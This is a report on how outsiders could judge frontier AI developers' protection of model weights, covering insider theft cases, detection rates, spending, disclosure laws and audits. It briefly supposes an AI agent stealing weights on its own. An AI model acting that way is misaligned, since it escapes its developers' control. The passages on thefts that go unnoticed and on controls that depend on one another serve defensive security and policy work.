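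The answer matters less for judging OpenAI's security level than for judging Saudi Arabia. An employee with a homemade recorder is the sort of insider that SL3 is supposed to stop. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's protection of what executives said in that room fell short of that standard in September 2026. The allegations are weak evidence about its protection of model weights, the subject of the Financial Times' rating, because a company could fail to find a microphone for weeks and still make its weights very hard to copy.

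### A year of uploads at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone further through the courts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes an indictment alleging that Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account over 346 days, from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. The original case concerned about 500 files, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000.

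Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. He still had his job 19 months after the first upload, so Google had either not noticed the uploads or not acted on them. Its door records did not help either. According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, an intern used Ding's badge several times while he was in China promoting his own company, so that he would appear to be in the office.

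This was a striking failure at a company that Thiergart says most people regard as a leader in security. Ding already had access to the files and copied them to an account on Google's own cloud, without needing a zero-day or a foreign intelligence service. The uploads ended more than three years before the December 2026 ratings, and Google has had plenty of time to block that route, so the case is better evidence of how long an insider can go unnoticed than of Google's present security level.

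The Ding case has also become weaker evidence about states. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that, at the time of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that they would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

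Courts are much better at establishing who took something than whom they took it for. A count of known state thefts from AI developers would have included Ding's case in July 2026 and might have excluded it in September, although the facts about the files hadn't changed.

### Why the known thieves are unusual

xAI sued a former researcher in August 2025, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. According to the complaint, he admitted this in writing once the company confronted him, Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports. These are one side's claims in a civil case, and they involve a competitor, not a state.

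Employees who steal to get a better job or start their own company are comparatively easy to catch, because they have to use what they took where others can see it. Ding, for example, circulated a document in November 2023 boasting of experience with Google's computing platform. An intelligence service would have passed the files to its own engineers and kept quiet. The public cases therefore overrepresent such employees and underrepresent the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

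Confirmed intrusions by outsiders are fewer. Prevention failed in the 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system, and both prevention and detection failed when contractors gained access to Anthropic's models in 2026. There is no evidence that the intruders copied weights in either case.

### What a quiet year proves

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would become known.

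Take a deliberately simple example. Either a state steals a developer's weights once every year, or it never does. Let p be the probability an observer gives to yearly theft at the start, and d the chance that any one theft becomes known. After a year with no known theft, the probability of yearly theft is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

If p is 50 per cent and d is 20 per cent, the result is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent, so a year of silence lowers the observer's estimate by less than 6 percentage points. Someone who started at 80 per cent would end the year at 76 per cent, and someone who started at 20 per cent would end it at 17 per cent, so the two would disagree almost as much as before.

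The table starts from 50 per cent and assumes that each theft has the same separate chance of becoming known.

| Chance that a theft becomes known | Probability of yearly theft after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 44% |
| 20% | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

Five years without a known theft, at 20 per cent, would be fairly good evidence, but it is generous to assume that the chances are independent from year to year. A state that has found an unnoticed way in will probably use it again, and the second theft will be as hard to detect as the first. The developer's network, staff and models in the fifth year would also have little in common with those in the first.

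The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, and it may be too high for the public, who learn of a theft only if the developer notices it and someone then discloses it. If developers notice 20 per cent of thefts and the public hears about half of those, d is 10 per cent, and a year with no reported theft lowers the probability only from 50 to 47 per cent. Judging by what RAND's interviewees said about unpublicised state attacks, the share disclosed could be well under half.

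Incident counts can even make a developer that is better at detecting theft look less secure. Suppose spies steal from two developers equally often, and one notices 40 per cent of the thefts while the other notices 10 per cent. If both disclose the same share of what they notice, the first will report four times as many thefts. The recorder at OpenAI became public knowledge because OpenAI searched the room, and a competitor that never searches its meeting rooms would have no such discovery to report.

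A developer could estimate its own detection rate by paying testers to steal decoy files and counting how often its staff noticed, but ten attempts would give only a rough estimate. If staff caught two of the ten, the measured rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 per cent. Staff would probably detect real state operations less often, because hired testers are easier to notice than an intelligence service's best people.

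## Why spending does not convert into a protection level

Outsiders who saw a developer's complete security budget would know S, its yearly spending, but not its security level. Anthropic is the best real example because it described several security measures within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. It published the cost of hardly any of them, and some would have no obvious place in a security budget.

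### A postponed training run

In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property (NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said that pre-training had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, treats the two announcements as the same delay, which seems right.

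The stated purpose of the delay had widened by then. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei wanted time both to protect the weights and to improve alignment. This makes it hard to attribute the delay to security. If each job takes six weeks and separate teams do them at the same time, dropping either one would not shorten the delay.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But even an audit would confirm only the length of the delay.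 In six weeks, a security team could finish an isolated network or discover that its design doesn't work.

### What six weeks might cost

A rough, illustrative price for the delay is

Deferred revenue = weekly revenue × share added by the new model × weeks of delay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would add 10 per cent to revenue, a six-week delay would defer about $0.8 billion, which is roughly the highest of the earlier estimates of Anthropic's annual security payroll.

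| Revenue added by the new model | Six-week delay | Ten-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

The calculation assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level, that the model's release slips by as much as its training, and that customers start paying more as soon as it is released. Revenue grew by 45 per cent in that quarter, so the first assumption probably makes the result too low. The second could make it too high, since Anthropic might recover some of the lost time after pre-training.

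Some of the revenue could also be lost permanently. Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the new model would have been the best available for twelve weeks before a competitor overtook it. If the competitor keeps to its schedule, a six-week delay leaves Anthropic with six weeks in the lead.

At Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, $0.8 billion of revenue yields about $85 million of profit. The margin on extra sales may be higher, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it.

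No security budget would include either figure, because a budget records what a company spends, and both figures are money Anthropic hasn't received. The delay belongs under lost research in Cedar's cost formula. Six weeks is 11.5 per cent of a year, but the share of the year's research lost must be smaller, since Sambad English reports that smaller projects are continuing.

The stock market doesn't provide a better price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that a major share index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

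### Counting repaired flaws

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *AI thinks different*, a post on the blog Birchtree, quotes him calling this number representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry, and agrees that it is nowhere near the highest.

The count is good evidence that Anthropic searched hard and can repair many flaws. But a flaw in a forgotten test page counts as much as one in the system that guards the weights. The count also doesn't measure how many flaws remain, which would be 100 if Anthropic started with 18,100 but 12,000 if it started with 30,000.

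The number of bugs found also depends on the tool. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested nine of its models on 21 known logic bugs, which are errors that make a program break one of its own rules. The researchers gave each model the unrepaired code of open-source programs such as the database SQLite. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A company whose software contained exactly these bugs could therefore have reported one, five or 15 repairs, depending on which model it used.

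Part of the improvement may come from memory, since the newest models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing the code. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the same three models' scores still rose, from zero to one and then five. The search method also mattered. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 by reviewing code and none by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to see what breaks. A developer that reports twice as many repairs next year may therefore have worse software, a better model or a better way of using the model.

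Finding a flaw in someone else's software doesn't fix it either. Anthropic identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, of which 629, or about 12 per cent, were confirmed as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A developer that uses software with an unpatched flaw may still be exposed, however much it spent on the search. Anthropic also has to guard its list of the roughly 4,500 flaws without a confirmed fix, because that list would be very useful to an intelligence service.

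### Costs in other departments' accounts

Anthropic now requires its teams to train and run its most sensitive models on the restricted computing clusters, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, Mathur reports. Both steps resemble the controlled weight storage in RAND's benchmarks. To assign a level, an assessor would also need to know how many people can enter the clusters, who repairs the machines and whether hardware limits what can leave. The plan to move more research implies that some secrets worth protecting are still outside such environments.

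The cost of restricting access to the clusters is hard to find in the accounts. If Anthropic restricts machines it already rents, it may pay the provider nothing extra. The cost is that other teams can't borrow the machines. For example, if a cluster costs $1 billion a year and the restrictions leave it idle for an extra 10 per cent of the time, Anthropic loses $100 million worth of computing. Its accounts would still record the whole $1 billion as computing.

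Replacing outside software can even make a budget smaller. Suppose a developer cancels a $20 million subscription and spends $5 million a year on its own program, written largely by AI. Spies then have one fewer supplier to compromise, and the developer's technology spending falls by $15 million. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading after the essay appeared, evidently because investors saw that Anthropic's plan could hurt software companies' sales. The effect on security is less certain, because a new program may contain the kind of flaws that years of use and outside testing would have exposed in the old one.

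Other security work involves a company's buildings. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* mentions office searches for hidden devices, for example. One company might charge these searches to its security budget and another to its facilities budget. The second would appear to spend less on security while doing the same work.

### Money that protects something else

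A large security budget may pay for work that leaves the weights no safer. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes defences against a common way of copying a model's abilities, in which companies use networks of fraudulent accounts to collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. Early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data these companies collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But someone who has stolen the weights can run the model on their own computers without an account.

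Preventing misuse can cost even more. Sambad English reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet the company's standards. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is waiting for better classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. The commentary also cites an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but they don't protect the weights, because an unreleased model is still stored on computers that a thief might reach.

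Protecting customers' data also competes for the security budget. A developer could spend $50 million on encrypting customers' conversations and deleting them on schedule. This would be valuable to customers, but if the weights are held on separate systems, it would not change the developer's security level for weights.

Some spending only restores protection that everyone thought they already had. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there from the start. Any developer relying on the affected methods was therefore less secure than its engineers believed, though its budget had not changed.

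The two companies have brought forward their switch to new encryption, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027. Their security spending may rise as a result. An outsider comparing 2027 with 2026 might think they were trying to reach a higher protection level, when much of the money would go toward maintaining the current one.

### Controls that depend on one another

Even money spent directly on protecting the weights buys very different amounts of protection depending on the developer's other defences. Suppose a spy has three independent ways to steal a developer's weights: through its network, an employee or a supplier. Each has a 20 per cent chance of success in a given year. The developer then spends $100 million on securing its network, which cuts the chance of theft by that route to 2 per cent.

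The chance that a spy who tries all three ways succeeds at least once fell from 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³) to 37 per cent (1 − 0.98 × 0.8²). A spy who tries only the easiest way still has a 20 per cent chance. The $100 million removed nine-tenths of the risk through the network, about a quarter of the risk from a spy who tries all three ways, and none of the risk from one who only bribes an employee.

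A control can also be useless until another is in place. If a limit on outgoing data means that stealing the weights takes six months, the developer has six months to notice. But if nobody reads the alarms, the limit only delays the theft. Reading alarms is similarly of little use if the weights can be copied out in ten minutes, before anyone has seen the alarm. The first control a developer buys may add almost no protection and the second a great deal, so an average cost per control would be misleading.

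Sometimes many controls depend on a single component. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a root of trust, which is the part of a chip that checks whether the machine is starting with approved software. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware. A developer might spend heavily on encrypted memory and signed programs, but an attacker who controlled the root of trust could undermine both.

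### A security team with AI agents

Budgets and headcounts have always been rough measures of security work, and AI is making them rougher. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. That ratio covers the whole company and may be quite different in security. If it did apply there, agents would add the working hours of 2,400 people to a team of 400, and the earlier payroll estimate would not include them.

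Counting that team as 2,800 people would be just as wrong. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In a security team, an agent that sorts alarms correctly gives an analyst more time for the dangerous ones, but an agent that raises six times as many alarms may cause the analyst to miss them.

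Frontier developers also have tools that other companies can't buy. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve future models, but it exempts security work once the model is cleared for internal use. Its security engineers can therefore have a better tool for finding bugs than anyone else has, without spending more on staff or licences. The training delay is meant to improve security, but by postponing Anthropic's next model it also postpones a tool that might find flaws the company's present models miss.

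### Security as a share of spending

Companies often judge their security budgets against what similar firms spend, as a share of technology spending or of revenue. For a frontier developer, the two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. The table applies benchmarks of 1 per cent of revenue and 10 per cent of technology spending to Anthropic's accounts. Both percentages are illustrative round numbers, not survey results, and the table counts all computing and infrastructure as technology spending.

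| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Security budget at 1% of revenue | $46 million | $163 million |
| Security budget at 10% of computing | $733 million | $895 million |

In 2025, the second benchmark implied 16 times as much security spending as the first, but by the first half of 2026 it implied only about five and a half times as much. The ratio fell because revenue had grown faster than computing, for reasons unrelated to spying.

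The highest estimate of Anthropic's security payroll, $795 million a year, looks high against one benchmark and low against the other. It is about 2.4 per cent of revenue at the rate of early 2026, more than twice the first benchmark, but 4.4 per cent of computing costs, less than half the second.

The technology ratio makes some sense for a bank, whose technology budget pays largely for the networks, programs and laptops that attackers try to enter. Anthropic's computing bill is closer to a manufacturer's spending on machinery. Business Today's figures for revenue and losses imply that computing made up about 58 per cent of its operating costs in 2025. Most of that spending presumably paid for chips used to train models and answer customers' questions, and adding a thousand identical chips to a guarded hall requires few extra guards.

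Anthropic, for example, will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is $37 billion a year, so a 10 per cent rule would call for $3.7 billion of extra security spending, more than five times what Cedar assumes staff, sites and development would cost at SL5. Anthropic does need some extra protection, since its models may run at more sites and it has to rely on another company's defences. But renting the chips doesn't let more people read the weights unless Anthropic gives them access.

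Leaving out spending on computing for models would make the ratio hard to compare with other firms' ratios. A developer that spends $400 million on security and $500 million on ordinary office technology would have a ratio of 80 per cent, and few firms would be comparable. An industry average would also come mostly from companies that expect attacks by criminals, so matching it would be a poor guide to whether a developer could stop a state.

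## What disclosure laws and codes make visible

Comparisons of security spending would be more useful if every developer had to report it in the same way. Governments have started requiring frontier developers to disclose information about their security, but mostly as descriptions. None of the rules covered here requires a developer to publish its security budget, its number of security staff or its position on RAND's scale. In California, a developer may not even have to report the theft of a model.

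### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

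SB 53 sets no minimum standard for those practices. Alder and Birch, the two invented firms with equal budgets, could both truthfully say in their published frameworks that they monitor their networks, hire outside testers and let only authorised employees use the weights. A reader couldn't tell that Alder has authorised several hundred people and Birch very few, which is much of the reason they are a level apart.

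The list of ten subjects also leaves out algorithmic secrets, although most known losses involve secrets. Even for weights, "unreleased" is ambiguous. It could mean all weights the developer hasn't published, or only those of models that customers can't use yet.

The law is more useful for tracking changes to a developer's framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 does not cover and called the change minor. A company making the same change today would have to publish its reasons, unless it judged the change immaterial.

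Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The redaction clause does not require them to send the full text to the state. The redactions could therefore hide either weaknesses or harmless details, as could those in Anthropic's August risk report.

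### Thefts that developers need not report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it for research, nobody is injured, so this clause does not require the developer to report the theft. If someone later used the stolen model in an attack that hurt people, the developer would have to report the theft once it discovered the connection.

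Another clause covers harm from catastrophic risks, including the loss of more than $1 billion of property. The loss has to come from an incident in which a frontier model itself does one of a few listed things, such as committing a theft without meaningful human supervision. A frontier model might well be worth more than $1 billion, but spies who stole its weights would not trigger this clause. An AI agent that stole the weights on its own might trigger it.

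None of the thefts and intrusions described earlier at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seems to meet the definition, because none is known to have led to injuries.

California's records law also exempts incident reports from public requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. If the first report lists no thefts of model weights, that won't be evidence that states aren't stealing them, because developers don't have to report thefts that cause no visible harm.

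### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The January text of those amendments, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses slightly stronger wording than SB 53. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights. A court might decide that "in detail" rules out general assurances, but the act isn't in force yet, so nobody has tested this. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. This deadline doesn't help with quiet thefts, because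 the amendments contain the same condition about death or injury.

An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, had no such condition. It counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If a state attacker stole a model with dangerous abilities, the theft could have met that test as soon as the developer discovered it. The final act replaced much of the bill with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

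New York may still get more information out of developers than California does. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. With that experience, the department might require developers to answer specific questions about their security instead of describing it in their own words, if its powers allow it.

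### Two frameworks compared

The leading developers published frameworks before any law required them to, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. The versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks described earlier are among the more specific on security, because both recommend that the whole industry adopt about SL4 security for models that could automate AI research.

Even these recommendations don't show which security level either company has reached, when it expects to reach SL4, how many employees can copy its weights, or how much it spends on protecting the weights.

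Anthropic's admission that it can't stop the most capable attackers is more informative, but the company made it in a risk report published under its own policy. SB 53's requirement to describe security practices would not by itself have led to the admission.

The duty to comply with a published framework could even make frameworks less informative, because company lawyers would recommend vague promises over specific ones. A developer breaks the law if it promises SL4 for its current models and reaches only SL3, but it could probably stay at SL2 legally if it had promised only "strong protections".

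### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

The code comes closer than the American state laws to producing a security level. Each signatory must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. In its reports on individual models, the developer explains how its measures meet the goal and how far they follow relevant standards or guidance. The code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance.

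The third draft, from March 2025, set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final text has no minimum level, so two signatories can set different goals and both comply. Neither version requires protection against state attackers, but the draft would have given every signatory the same threshold to meet, and an outsider could have treated a signature as a claim to have reached SL3.

This information goes mainly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules for these models. Developers send it their frameworks and model reports, and a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore know which attackers each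 signatory claims to stop, while researchers and customers have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

### What shareholders learn

American securities law is stricter than the state AI laws in one respect, because it can require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident that injured nobody. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, the company must publicly disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

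Whether a theft is material depends partly on the company's size. Suppose a stolen model costs its developer $1 billion in lost business. That would be 3 per cent of annual revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue ran at about $33 billion a year in the first half of 2026. It would be 0.3 per cent for a technology group ten times as large, which could more easily argue that investors didn't need to know. Damage to national security counts towards materiality only if it affects the company's value.

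Listed companies also have to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors, how the board oversees the work and what expertise the responsible managers have. They do not have to disclose a security budget, headcount or rating, so a company could comply fully without readers learning whether it could stop a competent criminal.

A company going public has to disclose even less about security. Its prospectus must describe its business, finances and main risks, but it doesn't need an equivalent of the annual report's cybersecurity section. The four-day rule applies only once a company starts reporting as a public one. However, investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives the company a strong reason to include anything important. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed a training run to protect its weights,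 a fact that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required it to publish.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it will have to describe how it manages security in its first annual report. If its financial year ends in December, that report is due by the end of March 2027. The report should show who is responsible for security and how the board supervises them, but it probably still won't include Anthropic's security budget.

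### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most promising federal proposal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the condition about death or injury. It would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any theft of them, as a critical safety incident. The developer would have 72 hours to report it to a new under secretary for AI security in the Department of Commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm.

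A developer that redacted a published document would also have to send the under secretary the full version. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including what they must contain about protecting weights. Those rules could require every developer to name the attackers it can stop, or to give its security level on a common scale. The bill does not guarantee this, so its value for measuring security would depend heavily on what the under secretary decided to require.

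The bill also counts security spending toward one of its thresholds, but this reveals almost nothing about how much developers spend on security. The strictest duties apply to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $5 billion. Development spending includes security along with training and evaluation, so a developer above the threshold could have spent $100 million on security, or $3 billion. The statement it files with the government covers its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not have to include the amount spent on security.

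Reporting every known theft would improve the evidence only modestly, because developers cannot report thefts they haven't noticed. In the earlier example, developers notice 20 per cent of thefts. If the public heard about all of those, a year with no reported thefts would lower an observer's estimate of the chance of a theft that year from 50 to 44 per cent. If the public heard about only half of them, the estimate would fall to 47 per cent.

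A developer might also be tempted to hide a theft. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so hiding a theft for a year could cost up to $365 million. A company about to sell shares might still fear the announcement more than the penalty.

The public would learn about incidents mainly from anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2028. The definition of an incident would still exclude the theft of algorithmic secrets, so a case like Linwei Ding's at Google would not appear in the totals. The bill's ban on false statements is also narrower than the one in California's SB 53. It covers statements in the reports published with new models that the developer knows are inaccurate, whereas SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about compliance with the developer's framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

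The FRONTIER Act could also remove existing sources of information. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and gives the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that if the under secretary had no interest in enforcement, nobody else could step in, including the states. That objection is a little too strong for the reporting duties, because the bill lets the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general sue developers that break them. But only the under secretary could turn a vague duty to describe security into a precise one.

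The bill may change a good deal, and it may not pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would expand incident reporting. If the bill is not law by the time the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

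H.R. 3919, another House bill, calls for an "AI Security Playbook", according to the text on congress.wiki. The playbook would identify levels of security and analyse how the government would help to achieve them, including through a hypothetical project in a highly secure government environment. It could improve estimates of what SL4 and SL5 involve, but it would not show how close any developer is to reaching them.

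### Whether more detail would help thieves

The case for compulsory disclosure is that voluntary figures can't be compared, since Anthropic gives a share of staff and Microsoft a number of engineers. California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Under a legal duty, readers also learn something when a company leaves a required answer blank, because the company has to explain why.

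Some details of a developer's defences would help attackers if published, such as which building holds the weights, which supplier made the monitoring software and how much data can leave before an alarm sounds. The redaction clauses rightly let developers withhold these details.

Totals are much less useful to a thief. Knowing that a company spends $450 million a year on security doesn't help anyone get past a guard or bribe an engineer, but it would help a lot in measuring the resource gap. If Anthropic published only that its security payroll was between $400 million and $500 million, the range estimated earlier would narrow from about $660 million to $100 million.

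Publishing a security level is a harder case, because a developer that admits to being at SL2 might attract criminals who had assumed they couldn't break into a famous company. The admission would matter less to a major intelligence service, which can learn a lot from former employees and from testing the defences. The developer could reduce the risk by reporting its level a year late, but its network would have changed by then.

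Another objection is that disclosure rules produce vague statements written by lawyers. Penalties for false statements encourage this, because vague statements are hard to prove false. A company can write that it "may be subject to sophisticated attacks", which is true whether its security is at SL1 or SL4.

Specific questions would help more than heavier penalties. A regulator could ask how many people are able to copy the full weights, whether the developer meets every item in RAND's SL3 benchmark, and how many full-time staff work on security, using a definition that stays the same each year. A company could still relabel some employees to make its security team look larger, but with a fixed definition it could do this only once, so the trend in later years would be more reliable.

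Some critics think any form of disclosure is too weak a remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. The group has a point, since a developer can comply with a duty to describe its security even if the description shows that the security is inadequate. But an agency that sets a minimum also has to find out who meets it, and a published description is of little help unless someone can inspect the systems described.

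The table compares what each set of rules reveals, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Security budget or headcount | Level or attackers | Theft of weights that injures nobody | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Neither | Only if the developer chooses to include them | No specific duty to report | Redacted passages; individual incident reports |
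| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Neither | As in California, but practices described "in detail" | No specific duty to report | Redacted passages; individual incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in 2025 | Neither | Attackers named to the AI Office; no minimum level | First report to the AI Office within five days if the breach is serious | Full frameworks and model reports |
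| US securities rules, company going public | In force | Neither | Neither | Only if leaving it out would mislead investors | Most details of security |
| US securities rules, listed company | In force | Neither | Neither; management and oversight only | Public within four business days of the company judging it material | Technical details; incidents judged immaterial |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Neither; security is an unseparated part of a spending threshold | Depends on later regulations | Report to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours | Redacted passages; individual incident reports |

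## What audits and confidential inspection could add

An inspector who can examine a developer's systems doesn't have to rely on its lawyers' descriptions of them. Brundage et al. (2026) begin their paper on auditing frontier AI with the problem that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' claims about safety and security. Several laws and agreements of 2026 give outsiders some access, but none clearly calls for them to assess whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights.

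### What an inspector can measure

An inspector could easily tell Alder from Birch, the invented firms whose published frameworks could look alike. The permissions system lists the accounts that can read the weights directly, and Alder's list would be far longer than Birch's. The inspector could also pick twenty past requests for access, check who approved each, and copy a decoy file to see whether anybody responds. Within days, they would know that Alder is no higher than SL2.

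Sampling works less well for finding stray copies. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. If 10 of a developer's 2,000 laptops did, an inspector who checked 100 at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. A financial auditor looking for common errors can accept such odds, but a spy needs only one copy of the weights. It would be better for the developer to search all 2,000 laptops with a program, after the inspector has planted a decoy to test the search.

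Anthropic's security payroll is estimated at between $133 million and $795 million a year. An inspector who saw the payroll records could replace that range with a single figure. The inspector would still miss most thefts that the developer never noticed.

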